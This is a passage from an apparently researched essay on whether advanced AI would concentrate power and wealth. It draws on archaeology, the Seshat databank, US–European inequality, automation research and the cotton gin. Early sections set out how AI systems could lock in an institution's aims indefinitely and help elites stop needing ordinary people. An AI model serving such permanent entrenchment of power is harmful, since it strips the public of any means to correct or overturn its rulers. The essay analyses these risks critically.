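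Trammell still thinks this is unlikely. Inventors keep coming up with new products that take the place of old favourites. Original Coca-Cola had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under 20% today, though many people still love it. People also have limited time. A concert takes up an evening, so the better machine-made entertainment gets, the more a person gives up by going to hear a human. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation now total less than 0.6% of the economy. Even if Trammell is wrong about incomes, singers would have less power over a government than engineers do now, because a country can go a month without concerts but not without electricity.

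### Why the result might last

Powerful people have always lost power eventually. Rulers die, their heirs are incompetent, officials pursue their own interests and generals change sides. A regime with a 2% chance of falling in any year has about a 13% chance of lasting a century. If AI removed most of these dangers and cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, the regime would have about a 90% chance of lasting a century and a better than one in three chance of lasting a thousand years.

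Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022) how AI might do this. An institution could record its founders' aims in great detail, perhaps in AI systems that could interpret them in new cases. It could store many copies and compare them regularly. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of damage between checks, the chance that three or more are damaged is about one in 100,000, so a majority vote would nearly always restore the original. AI officials could then carry out these aims without ageing or pursuing goals of their own. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years if it had reliably obedient AI and faced no rival strong enough to destroy it.

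Those conditions are demanding. Current AI systems are not reliably obedient, and copying a plan perfectly would also preserve its flaws. The argument shows that decay would no longer be inevitable, but not that anyone will get into a position to prevent it. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) adds other ways in which this century's decisions could last, including space settlement and people who never die. Trammell and Patel also expect private fortunes to last longer, because families could set up trusts that stop their descendants from spending the money.

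If lock-in is possible, the long-run value of D depends less on how unequal the first years of advanced AI would be than on whether anybody could change the result later. History has many examples of hierarchies growing steeper for fifty years, as one might under AI, but a hierarchy that nobody could ever overturn would be new. Even a small chance of that could outweigh everything else in the calculation. The same is true of permanent good outcomes. A society might use AI to protect elections or a fair division of wealth permanently, and giving up AI would remove that possibility too.

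### Taxes and shared ownership

Trammell and Patel do not think extreme inequality is inevitable, and they point out that redistribution should get easier in one respect. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard, but that reason for low taxes would disappear if nobody's work mattered. They recommend a steep tax on capital, especially large inheritances, and they want it to be worldwide because robot factories could be built anywhere, even where there are no educated workers. If returns were 100% a year, investors could put twice as much capital in a low-tax country as in a high-tax one within a year by choosing where to build next. A tax haven that attracted enough robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

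Albrecht thinks such a tax would hurt workers for as long as people still had jobs. If savers insist on 4% after tax, a 50% tax means an investment has to earn 8% before tax. Investors would build fewer machines until the return rose that far, and workers with fewer machines to use would earn less. A worldwide tax wouldn't prevent this, because people could still avoid it by saving less. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth but think it is worthwhile anyway. They also mention a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, which would not discourage saving. But that would make spending more equal while the same few people still owned the robots, so it would do much more to reduce poverty than to spread power.

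O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) go further in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* and propose treating AI as a commons, alongside a wealth tax and a basic income. State ownership has a weakness, since a government that owned all the machines would need its citizens even less than private companies do. Any of these schemes also requires voters who still have the power to impose it. Owning shares directly would give people more security than a payment from the state, but only while courts uphold their ownership.

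Trammell and Patel hope that ordinary people could keep some power even if their work were no longer needed. They suggest that power may come from being able to destroy things as well as from being necessary for production, and that societies could deliberately spread power among their members, much as people who no longer do physical work stay fit by going to the gym. One of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in a comment on their essay that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a government afraid of its citizens would have a reason to control them more tightly. This seems right, and a population that could get its way only by threatening a catastrophe would have little democracy left.

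### Cheap models in many hands

Another hope is that AI will be too cheap for anyone to monopolise. Carvalho says one of the dangers he describes, a few AI companies dominating the economy and politics, depends on how hard it is for others to catch up with them. If anyone could download a model nearly as good as the best, those companies could not charge very much or cut off a country that displeased them. Plotters would also find it harder to keep the strongest systems to themselves.

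But he adds that his other dangers, including the end of elites' need for ordinary people, don't depend on this. If the best model in the world were free, a person with one chip and a company with a million chips would have equally clever systems, but the company could still get a million times as much done. The profits would go to whoever owned chips, robots, land and power stations instead of to whoever trained the model. A clerk whom a ministry no longer needed would still have nothing to withhold from it, because the ministry could download the free model too. Cheap models would therefore spread power among companies and countries more than from owners to everyone else.

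### Would people let it happen?

All these scenarios assume that people don't stop the process. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, considers this a serious mistake. He says that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts describe the positive feedback in which each loss of influence leads to the next, but leave out the negative feedback that would slow or reverse these losses. People who saw their jobs and votes losing value would form movements, elect different governments and perhaps fight. Their expectations could have effects before the technology does, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička therefore thinks the largest upheavals may come from the belief that advanced AI is near.

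*Gradual Disempowerment* discusses resistance, but it expects competition to remove those who resist and companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics. Jedlička is right that this is an assumption about politics, and that a forecast without conflict looks unlike most of history. He shows that the future could go in more ways than the gradual accounts allow, but not that any of them would turn out better. A violent struggle over AI could leave government power more concentrated than a quiet decline would.

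The industrial revolution is the obvious precedent for negative feedback. Carvalho describes how its upheaval brought the threat of socialist revolution, and how governments responded with pensions, unemployment insurance and public schools. The workers they were responding to had leverage because factory owners needed them and they could stop production by walking out. Resistance to AI would have the same force only while companies and armies still depended on people, so a movement that waited until most jobs had gone would have lost its best leverage. People who hold this view therefore have reason to want a pause even if they doubt that a permanent ban would last. During the pause, workers could still strike for a share in the machines, or for laws about whom AI systems must obey, and owners would still have something to lose by refusing.

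## Do societies with different technologies end up with the same hierarchies?

If people build the same hierarchies whatever tools they have, a world without advanced AI would be about as unequal as a world with it, and D would be close to zero. The history of the Americas comes close to an experiment that tests this. People from Siberia arrived there at least 15,000 years ago. Rising seas then flooded the land bridge they had crossed, and until 1492 the two hemispheres had almost no contact.

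By the early 1500s, some societies on the two sides of the Atlantic looked rather alike. In 1519 Hernán Cortés found that the Aztecs had a king, hereditary nobles, tax collectors and a capital, Tenochtitlan, bigger than any city in Spain. The Incas ruled perhaps ten million people and recorded what their subjects owed on knotted cords. Yet nobody in the Americas smelted iron or used wheeled vehicles, and the largest domestic animal, the llama, carried light loads but never pulled a plough. Barnett and colleagues cite these similarities as evidence that certain social structures have to appear at a given stage of development.

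The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spaniards shows that a society can have kings and nobles without iron, carts or horses. But both societies lived on intensively farmed grain, and farming is a technology too, so the comparison doesn't show that hierarchy appears whatever the technology. Testing that broader claim requires looking at societies that didn't farm and finding a way to measure how steep their hierarchies were.

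### Inequality in floor plans

Most ancient societies left no tax records, but many left the foundations of their houses. Archaeologists can calculate a Gini coefficient from these by using floor area in place of income. Suppose one village has five houses of 40, 50, 50, 60 and 110 square metres, and another has houses of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 150. The Gini coefficient is 0.24 in the first village and 0.39 in the second. (This is the version that averages the gaps over distinct pairs, which suits sites with only a handful of houses.)

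*Greater Post-Neolithic Wealth Disparities in Eurasia than in North and Mesoamerica* (Kohler, Smith and colleagues, 2017) did this for 63 sites or groups of sites, the oldest about 11,000 years old. It compared the results with figures anthropologists had calculated for several kinds of wealth in 17 recent societies.

| Way of life | House sizes, ancient sites (median Gini) | Wealth, recent societies (average Gini) |
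|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Small-scale gardening | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Agriculture | 0.35 | 0.44 |

House sizes seem to understate inequality among hunter-gatherers and farmers, but the three ways of life rank in the same order in both columns. So levels of inequality differ between societies that get their food in different ways.

For roughly the first 2,500 years after a region took up farming, house sizes grew more unequal at a similar pace in both hemispheres. After that, inequality kept rising in Eurasia but levelled off or fell in North America and Mesoamerica (Mexico and its southern neighbours). Houses from Old Babylonian Mesopotamia have a Gini coefficient of 0.40, compared with 0.12 for Teotihuacan, a huge Mexican city at a similar distance from the start of local farming. State size and autocracy can't explain the gap between the hemispheres, because the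 Eurasian states in the sample tended to be slightly smaller and less autocratic.

Kohler and colleagues attribute the difference to large animals. A family with oxen could plough far more land than it could dig by hand, but only richer families could afford oxen, which they could hire out to the rest. As these families farmed more land, more of their neighbours had none. Later, mounted warriors built large houses and conquered enormous territories, and all 30 of the largest states between 3000 and 600 BC were in the Old World. The Chinese sites fit this account less well, because they were about as unequal as sites further west even before anyone there ploughed with animals. A proposed explanation is that some Chinese households owned many more pigs than others.

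### A thousand more sites

In April 2025 many of the same archaeologists published a much larger collection of papers. Their database covers about 53,000 buildings in some 4,000 settlements (Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman, 2025, *Introducing the Special Feature on housing differences and inequality*). Most of the analyses use the nearly 1,200 settlements with floor areas for at least five houses from the same period. Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, dated each settlement relative to when farming became common nearby.

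| Years since farming became common | Sites | Average Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or no farming | 121 | 0.22 |
| 0 to 1,500 | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 | 103 | 0.37 |

Farming made little difference to inequality for its first 1,500 years. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* covers the 4,000 years around the arrival of crops and finds almost no increase in inequality worldwide. *But some were more equal than others* reports that inequality at Çatalhöyük, an early farming town in Turkey, rose in the middle of the town's history and then fell, perhaps because the residents deliberately held it down. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* shows that average house-size inequality in and around Hungary was about the same in late prehistory as in early prehistory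 (0.20 and 0.21).

Inequality grew mainly where villages became part of a larger system of towns and capitals. Independent villages kept a Gini coefficient of around 0.25 for thousands of years after they began to farm, while the settlements at the top of these systems became steadily more unequal. On average, the coefficient was about 0.10 higher at the top of such a system than at the bottom. Small communities could stay fairly equal with almost any technology, but they couldn't stay independent in the long run. Independent villages disappear from the sample about 6,500 years after the start of farming, as larger societies absorbed or replaced them, which is what Dafoe's theory of military-economic competition would predict.

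A further condition was a shortage of land. Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality*, divided the sites by whether labour or land limited production. An extra worker adds more output than an extra field in a labour-limited economy, where land is plentiful, and less in a land-limited one. The average Gini coefficient was 0.24 at the 734 labour-limited sites and 0.39 at the 442 land-limited ones, about the same as in the two invented villages. Parents can leave land to their children, and workers with no unclaimed land to move to have to accept worse terms from landowners.

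This is the closest archaeological parallel to the economic argument about advanced AI. AI would make labour abundant, much as population growth did, while chips, energy and land would be scarce. The parallel suggests that a world without advanced AI would be more equal than one with it, but still not very equal, because most land has long had owners.

### Horses, iron and an unfinished experiment

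In the larger sample, riding is still associated with greater inequality after allowing for other differences between sites. Ploughing with animals is associated with slightly less inequality worldwide, but with slightly more in Asia and Europe taken separately, so the argument about oxen is weaker than it looked in 2017. The Great Plains of North America, which horses reached after the Spanish conquest, provide a later test of the argument about horses. *The Rise and Fall of Plains Indian Horse Cultures* (Hämäläinen, 2003) describes how some families there built up large herds while others had few animals or none.

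Iron had the opposite effect, and sites with iron smelting were more equal overall. Kohler and colleagues suggest that cheap iron tools helped poor farmers more than they helped the rich. Cheap iron weapons may also have let rulers raise mass armies, whose soldiers could bargain for more. But in the first 1,500 years of farming, sites with iron were more unequal, perhaps because iron was still rare. The effect of a technology on inequality seems to depend on how many people can get it.

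It is less clear whether the Americas were on a different path from Eurasia or at an earlier point on the same one. When Bogaard and colleagues pooled all the American sites, inequality rose and then fell. They think land-limited farming was less durable there because, without plough animals, it depended on getting large numbers of people to build terraces and canals. But when Kohler and colleagues separated capitals from villages, they found that inequality in the capitals was still rising quickly when the Europeans arrived. Both findings can be true if many of the later sites were small and fairly equal. The American record also stops about 4,000 years after farming became common, while the Asian one runs for about 8,000. Because of the conquest, nobody can know whether American capitals would have become as unequal as Babylon with another 4,000 years.

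### How much governments mattered

Together, these factors explain only about a third of the variation between sites. *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time* (Feinman, Quequezana and Green, 2025) attributes some of the rest to government. Regional experts rated each society as more collective or more autocratic, based on its political economy, leadership and architecture. Among settlements at the top of their local system, the number of levels in that system explains 22% of the variation in Gini coefficients. A score that adds autocracy to the number of levels explains 30%, and 42% among settlements with at least 50 measured houses.

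Some large states were governed collectively and stayed fairly equal. Athens, Teotihuacan and Mohenjo-daro, a Bronze Age city in what is now Pakistan, had low Gini coefficients. Of 29 capitals of large collective states, only Tenochtitlan and Xochicalco, both in Mexico, were more unequal than the trend for autocratic capitals. Feinman and colleagues argue that herds, metals and trade routes gave rulers wealth they could hoard without relying on much labour, while rulers who lived off their people's work had to keep them willing to stay. Drago and Laine make nearly the same argument about oil and AI.

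The evidence linking government to inequality is partly circular, though, because a palace both makes a city's house sizes more unequal and counts as evidence of autocracy when experts rate the architecture. In their introduction to the collection, Kohler and colleagues add that the difference between collective and autocratic sites is considerable but not statistically significant by the usual standards.

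None of the factors affected inequality the same way everywhere. Central Mexico became more unequal after Teotihuacan declined, while England became more equal after Roman rule ended, so even collapse didn't reliably reduce inequality. Feinman and colleagues conclude that growth in population and administration raised the maximum inequality a society could reach, but that many societies stayed well below it.

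### What floor plans miss

House sizes and written records give fairly similar estimates of inequality where archaeologists can compare them. On the Greek island of Delos, the Gini coefficient is 0.54 based on houses and 0.51 based on inscriptions about wealth. For Tenochtitlan, it is 0.75 based on houses and 0.8 based on Spanish records of income.

But a floor plan doesn't show who owned the house. In Edinburgh in 1860, tenants rented 87% of private homes, so the size of a home there may reflect the tenant's income but not the landlord's wealth. Enslaved people's housing is hard to find, which makes slave societies look more equal than they were. The figures also compare houses within one settlement, so a village of equally poor farmers looks equal even if they send half their grain to a distant king. *Toward multiscalar measures of inequality in archaeology* confirms that measured inequality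 depends on which houses are grouped together.

The largest gap is power. A priest could live in an ordinary house and still decide who went to war.

### The Seshat databank

Seshat, a databank of past societies, records political organisation more directly. It covers features such as population, territory, ranks of officials, writing and money. Peter Turchin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, used Seshat to compare 414 societies from 30 regions over about 10,000 years. They combined 51 variables into nine measures and found that a single scale captured about three quarters of the variation in them. A society with a large population usually also had many ranks of officials, written records and some form of money, whichever continent it was on. An exception was the Incas, who ran an empire without money or ordinary writing.

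The single scale is partly a result of what Seshat measures. Most of the nine measures concern size or the tools for managing size, so we would expect them to rise together. None of them measures how unequal people were. *The two types of society* (Miranda and Freeman, 2020) largely reproduced the result with a different statistical method, which makes a mathematical accident less likely, but it used the same databank, so any errors in the data would affect both studies.

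*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 possible causes of social complexity in more than 100,000 combinations. The best model combined productive agriculture with military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry. *Rise of the war machines* (2021), an earlier study by Seshat researchers, found that the main causes of military technology itself were world population, contact between regions, and the earlier arrival of iron and horse riding. The size and government of individual states played no major part.

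These two results are probably the best statistical support for determinism about hierarchy. Rulers apparently had little control over which weapons appeared in the world, and those weapons then affected how large and layered states became. But iron goes with bigger states in one database and with more equal houses in the other. A technology can add levels of hierarchy while making living standards more equal, so an argument that AI would concentrate power doesn't by itself show that it would make incomes more unequal, nor does an argument that it would make incomes more unequal show that it would concentrate power.

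Critics have mostly attacked Seshat's data. In 2019 some of the same researchers published a paper in *Nature* on whether belief in moralising gods came before or after large societies. *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim et al., 2021) showed that the 2019 paper had treated missing evidence of such beliefs as evidence that nobody held them. The finding disappeared without that assumption, and the researchers retracted the 2019 paper. Historians also complained that research assistants had coded much of the material with too little help from specialists. The studies of complexity use features that leave better traces than beliefs do, such as roads and coins, so the retraction doesn't invalidate them. But the record is still thinnest for early societies and those without writing, which matter most for comparing the hemispheres.

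### Grain that rulers could seize

Agriculture may have led to states because of which crops people grew rather than how much they grew. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2022) contrasts cereals with roots such as cassava. Cereals ripen at a known time, and farmers have to harvest and store them, so a tax collector or thief knows when to come and where to look. Cassava can stay in the ground for a year or more and rots within days of being dug up, so there is little to confiscate. Farmers who store grain therefore attract rulers, and may also want one ruler to protect them from others.

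To separate this explanation from the older idea that food surpluses produce states, Mayshar and colleagues used soil and climate data to estimate where cereals would yield more calories than roots. Societies in those places had hierarchies with more levels. Higher land productivity alone had no similar effect.

So a fairly small technical difference, whether food keeps, could have large political consequences. It explains less about when states formed, since people grew cereals for thousands of years before the first ones. Hawaii also fits poorly, because its powerful chiefs and kings lived largely on taro, a root crop. But Hawaiians grew much of their taro in irrigated fields, which were scarce and impossible to hide, and this is consistent with the explanation based on land. Under either explanation, the politics of AI should depend partly on how easily AI can be seized. In this respect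 a data centre is more like a granary than a cassava field, because it is large, immobile and easy to cut off from power.

### The Moriori and the Maori

Differences between continents may reflect culture, but the Maori and the Moriori began as a single people. In about 1500, Polynesians from New Zealand settled the Chatham Islands, some 800 kilometres to the east, and became the Moriori. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Jared Diamond (1997) calls the result a natural experiment. The settlers' tropical crops wouldn't grow in the cold climate, so they lived by fishing, gathering and hunting seals. They numbered only about 2,000, had no strong chiefs, and gave up war under a ban on killing that they traced to an ancestor called Nunuku. In northern New Zealand, the Maori kept farming, stored sweet potatoes in pits, built forts and had chiefs and slaves.

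The Māori and Moriori had the same ancestors but diverged within a few centuries, which is a serious problem for the view that people carry the same hierarchy with them everywhere. Farming alone may not explain the difference, because the Moriori were also few and isolated, and they chose to ban killing and kept to the ban.

In 1835 about 900 Maori, armed with guns, arrived in the Chatham Islands on a European ship. The Moriori who lived there met in council and decided to keep Nunuku's law, which forbade killing. The newcomers killed hundreds of them and enslaved the rest. Isolation had protected the Moriori's peaceful and fairly equal society for more than three centuries, and it ended soon after outsiders could reach the islands. Countries that gave up advanced AI while others didn't would have no such isolation to protect them.

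### Cities without palaces

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow (2021) argue in *The Dawn of Everything* that large populations have never needed kings. About 6,000 years ago in Ukraine, people of the Trypillia culture built settlements with well over a thousand houses arranged in rings, where archaeologists have found no palace. Mohenjo-daro had drains, brick houses and a great public bath, but no known royal tomb. In Teotihuacan, from about AD 300, most of perhaps 100,000 people lived in well-built apartment compounds. Graeber and Wengrow think the residents had turned away from a more authoritarian government.

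House sizes support the claim that Trypillia, Teotihuacan and Mohenjo-daro were relatively equal. The explanation for Trypillia may be simple. Bogaard and colleagues class it as labour-limited, so families had land to spare and could have moved away from anyone who tried to rule them. Teotihuacan and Mohenjo-daro were land-limited and ought to have been much more unequal, so politics is a better explanation for their equality. These two cities are strong evidence that technology and a large population don't determine how unequal a society is.

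These sites are weaker evidence that nobody ruled, because a city can have fairly equal houses under a council, a priesthood or a king who lives modestly. Rulers don't always leave palaces, and nobody has deciphered the writing of Mohenjo-daro. At Teotihuacan, somebody organised the building of enormous pyramids and the sacrifice of well over a hundred people beneath one of them. Archaeologists also disagree about whether people lived in the largest Trypillia settlements all year.

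Some societies that didn't farm also had steep hierarchies. Fishing societies on the Pacific coast of North America had nobles and slaves, and some of their ancient villages have Gini coefficients as high as 0.38, close to the average for land-limited farmers. Salmon return to the same places every year, so a family that controls a good fishing site can pass it down, just as a farming family can pass down a field.

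### Whether the pattern would hold for AI

Steep hierarchies have appeared in societies with and without ploughs, and in societies that lived on grain, taro or salmon. Some large societies have kept their hierarchies shallow, but nobody has found a technology whose absence reliably prevents steep ones. A world that gave up advanced AI would still have farms, factories, armies and computers, so it would probably still have rulers and rich people. History gives much less reason to think they would be as powerful or as rich as they would be with AI.

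One limit on inequality in the past came from poverty. If a tiny elite takes everything except what the rest need to stay alive, then

highest possible Gini ≈ 1 − s/μ

where s is the income a person needs to survive and μ is the average income. Branko Milanovic, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson (2011) use this reasoning in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*. In a farming society where the average income is twice what people need to survive, the Gini coefficient can't go above about 0.5. If the average is 20 times that amount, the limit is 0.95. Advanced AI could raise average income a great deal, and so raise the limit, but as Teotihuacan shows, a society doesn't have to go anywhere near its limit.

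The formula also assumes that the elite has to keep everyone else alive. This was true in some form of every society in these databases, because oxen needed drivers, horses needed riders, and landowners needed labourers to bring in the harvest. Archaeologists know of no society whose rulers could do without everyone else's work, as rulers might if AI could do all of it.

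## Does one technology produce different inequality under different institutions?

Teotihuacan and Babylon had different animals and tools as well as different governments, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in their house sizes came from politics. Rich countries since 1980 make an easier comparison. Offices in France and the United States got personal computers, the internet and smartphones within a few years of each other. If technology alone determined inequality, it should have risen about as much in both countries.

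The share of income going to the richest 1% rose far more in the United States than in Europe. Blanchet, Chancel and Gethin (2020), in *Why is Europe More Equal than the United States?*, combined household surveys with tax records and national accounts for 26 European countries, because surveys alone miss much of the income of the rich. Between 1980 and 2017, the top 1% share of pre-tax income rose from 8% to 11% in Europe and from 11% to 21% in the United States. After taxes and benefits, it rose from 7% to 9% in Europe and from 9% to 16% in the United States. Chancel, in *The Elephant Curve of Global Inequality and Growth*, used earlier estimates that put Western Europe's share level with the American one in 1980, at close to 10%.

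The gap was still there in 2024. *World Inequality Report 2026* (Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues, 2025) puts the top 1%'s share of income that year at 20.7% in the United States, 13.2% in Germany, 12.2% in Denmark, 11.8% in France and 9.1% in Italy. The poorer half of the population gets 13% of income in the United States and between 19% and 23% in the other four countries.

These countries use much the same technology but don't own equal amounts of it. Microsoft and Google sell worldwide and many of their largest shareholders are American, so part of the American increase may come from making computers and software rather than from the country's laws. That can't be the whole explanation. According to Kenworthy's *Income distribution*, the top 1% share has risen nearly as fast since 1979 in Canada, Ireland, Korea and the United Kingdom, most of which have no technology companies of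 that size. It has risen little or not at all in Japan, Sweden and Switzerland.

### Before or after tax

Blanchet and colleagues argue that Europe is more equal than the United States mainly because its incomes are more equal before the government redistributes them. In an early draft, they attributed at least two thirds of Europe's resistance to rising inequality to this. Western and Northern European countries do tax and redistribute more, about 47% of national income against 35% in the United States. But by their count, the United States gives a larger share of its national income to the poorest half than any European country does. In a London School of Economics blog post, they name equal access to education and healthcare, unions and labour market rules as the main causes of Europe's more equal incomes before redistribution.

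The result depends on what counts as redistribution. People's Policy Project's *The Trouble with Analyzing Redistribution* (2022) objects that Blanchet and colleagues treat old-age, disability and unemployment benefits as income before tax. Public pensions are among the largest European government programs, and in these accounts pensions come to about 17% of national income. If they are counted as redistribution instead, redistribution accounts for much more of the reduction in inequality. But pension systems and unions are both institutions, so the dispute is about which institutions hold inequality down, and neither side attributes the gap to different technology.

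### Bargaining and skill

Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed in *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes* (2014) that cuts in top tax rates led executives to bargain harder for pay. If the top rate is 80%, a chief executive who talks the board into an extra million dollars keeps $200,000. If it is 30%, the executive keeps $700,000 and so has more reason to bargain. Piketty and colleagues compared 18 rich countries since 1960 and found that the top 1% share of income rose most where governments had cut top tax rates most. If lower taxes had made the rich work harder or invent more, those countries should also have grown faster than the others. They did not, so the researchers suspect that much of the extra pay came at other people's expense. Comparing growth in 18 countries can test this only roughly, because so much else affects growth.

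They estimated that the top 1% share rises roughly with the square root of the fraction of an extra dollar that the rich keep after tax:

new share = old share × √(fraction kept now / fraction kept before)

The top American tax rate fell from 70% in 1980 to about 40% in 2017, so the fraction of each extra dollar that top earners kept doubled from 0.3 to 0.6. That would raise their share of income from 11% to 15.6%, nearly half of the actual rise. But the law already capped the rate on salaries at 50% in 1980, and starting from that rate, the predicted share is only 12%. On this estimate, tax cuts explain between a tenth and a half of the American increase. Weaker unions, finance and changed ideas about fair pay may account for some of the rest.

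The main rival account is that computers favour skill. They make an engineer more productive and do a filing clerk's job, so employers want more graduates and fewer clerks. Economists describe this as a race between technology and education:

yearly growth of graduates' relative pay = (growth in relative demand − growth in relative supply) / σ

Here σ measures how easily employers can replace graduates with other workers, and Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy put it at about 1.4 for the United States in 1992. Suppose technology raises the relative demand for graduates by 3.5% a year. If universities raise the relative supply at the same rate, graduates' relative pay does not change. If supply grows by only 2.1% a year, their relative pay rises by 1% a year, or 28% over 25 years. So even in the account that treats technology as the main cause of wage gaps, two countries with the same computers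 will have different gaps if one expands its universities faster.

The skill account also explains inequality at the very top poorly. About a third of American adults have a degree, and nearly all of them are outside the top 1%. A theory about the gap between graduates and clerks can't explain why chief executives pulled so far ahead of engineers.

### How much automation explains

The strongest evidence for technology comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), the source of the large figure for automation that Acemoglu gave in his UNESCO lecture. They divided American workers into 500 groups by sex, age, education, ethnicity and country of birth, and estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over. Nobody records this directly, so they built it from three things that people do record:

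displacement of a group = sum over industries of (share of the group's pay earned there × its relative concentration in routine jobs there × fall in labour's share of that industry's income due to automation)

A hypothetical group of workers earned half its pay in car factories and half in hospitals in 1980. In the factories, the group was 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs as workers overall. Automation then cut labour's share of income by 20% in the car industry and left it unchanged in hospitals. The group's displacement is 0.5 × 1.5 × 20%, or 15%.

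Acemoglu and Restrepo found that each 10 percentage points of displacement was associated with a fall of about 16% in a group's wages relative to other groups, so the hypothetical workers' relative wages would have fallen by about 24%. Differences in displacement account for 50% to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016. Accounting for the decline of unions and for companies' market power barely changed the result. About half of the groups had lower real earnings at the end of the period than in 1980, Acemoglu said in the lecture that Le Grand Continent published. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation cut the real wages of men who had not finished high school by 8.8%.

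Those losses might have been smaller if the machines had been better. Acemoglu calls much of this technology "so-so" automation, and self-checkout tills are his usual example. They take work from cashiers but save the shop very little, so they don't raise productivity enough to lower prices or create jobs elsewhere.

The estimate compares average wages between groups, so it doesn't measure how far pay has diverged among men of the same age and education. It also leaves out income from shares and businesses, which matters a great deal for people with the highest incomes.

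### Why both can be right

If automation explains most of the change in American wages, it may seem that little is left for institutions to explain. But the two causes multiply. Write the effect on a group's wages as

change in wages = −β × displacement

where β is how hard displacement hits wages in a given country. Unions, minimum wages, retraining and the ease of firing people all affect β. Now take two groups with displacement of 5% and 25%, and two countries that automate identically. In the first, β is 1.6, so the groups lose 8% and 40%, and the gap between them grows by 32 points. In the second, β is 0.4, so they lose 2% and 10%, and the gap grows by 8 points.

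Both groups in each country live under the same laws, so displacement explains all of the difference between them, and a study of one country can't detect the effect of those laws. Institutions explain all of the difference between the two countries, which have the same machines. The first country would have avoided 24 of its 32 points with the second country's institutions, and all 32 without the machines.

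Industrial robots have affected workers differently in the United States and Germany. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in an earlier study that one more robot per thousand workers lowered American wages by about 0.4% and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. Germany has long had many more robots per worker than the United States. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues reported in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that German regions with more robots lost manufacturing jobs but gained about as many in services. Factory workers there were no more likely to lose their jobs, and most stayed with the same employer, often moving to different work. German works councils and unions give employers good reasons to retrain people instead of dismissing them, though Germany also makes many of the robots, which must have helped.

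German institutions did not protect everyone. Companies hired fewer young people into manufacturing, and labour's share of income fell in the regions with the most robots. Acemoglu said in his lecture that wage inequality in Sweden fell during years when overall inequality rose, partly because of capital income. Unions in both countries seem to have been much better at protecting wages and jobs than at getting workers a share of profits.

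### Cotton and slavery

The cotton gin is Acemoglu's clearest example of a technology that enriched only the people in charge. Most of the American South could grow only short-staple cotton, and a person needed about a day to pick the sticky seeds out of one pound of it. With Eli Whitney's 1793 gin, one worker could clean about 50 pounds a day. Cotton became profitable hundreds of miles inland, and planters used enslaved people to grow it.

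| | Cotton crop (bales) | Enslaved people in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 3,000 | 698,000 |
| 1800 | 73,000 | 894,000 |
| 1840 | 1,350,000 | 2,487,000 |
| 1860 | 3,840,000 | 3,954,000 |

The cotton crop grew more than a thousandfold in 70 years. The enslaved population grew less than sixfold, mostly through births, because Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808. The free population grew faster. The national total is therefore poor evidence of the gin's effect, and the change in where enslaved people lived is better evidence. Between 1790 and 1860 the number of enslaved people rose from 293,000 to 491,000 in Virginia, an old tobacco state, and from 29,000 to 462,000 in Georgia. Traders and migrating planters forced about a million people to move south and west, often separating them from their families. Acemoglu says conditions got worse for most of them. In a free labour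 market, planters who wanted more workers would have had to offer higher wages, but these planters bought people and whipped them to make them work.

Slavery might have lasted in the United States even without the cotton gin, though there were some signs of decline before it. Tobacco had worn out much of the soil in Virginia and Maryland. Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780. Virginia made it easier for owners to free people in 1782, and by 1800 it had about 20,000 free black residents, but it also had 346,000 enslaved ones. South Carolina and Georgia had insisted on protection for the slave trade when they negotiated the Constitution in 1787, six years before Whitney invented the gin. Slavery also lasted longer in Cuba and Brazil than in the United States, without depending on cotton. Cuba grew sugar with slave labour until 1886, and Brazil grew coffee with it until 1888.

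Without the cotton gin, slavery would probably have spread over less of the country, owners would have had less money at stake, and abolition might have come sooner and with less bloodshed. It is much less likely that slavery would have faded away by itself. Had Whitney never built his gin, very little would have changed, because other mechanics were working on gins and British mill owners were desperate for cotton.

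The American South after the Civil War comes close to an experiment in using the same technology under different laws. By 1880 it was growing more cotton than in 1860, still with gins but without slavery. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated in *One Kind of Freedom* (1977) that people enslaved on large plantations had received about 22% of what they produced, in food, clothing and shelter. Black sharecroppers in 1879 received a little over half. Emancipation raised their share of the crop more than any change in the gin could have. Output per person had fallen by about half, largely because freed families worked fewer hours and kept children and many women out of the fields, yet their material income was about 29% higher. They were still very poor, and landlords and merchants kept many of them in debt.

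### Facial recognition in China

In these cases, existing institutions shaped the technology's effects. A technology can also strengthen the institution that buys it. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested this in *AI-tocracy* (2023), using records of nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts and news reports of more than 9,000 protests and other incidents of unrest. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area.

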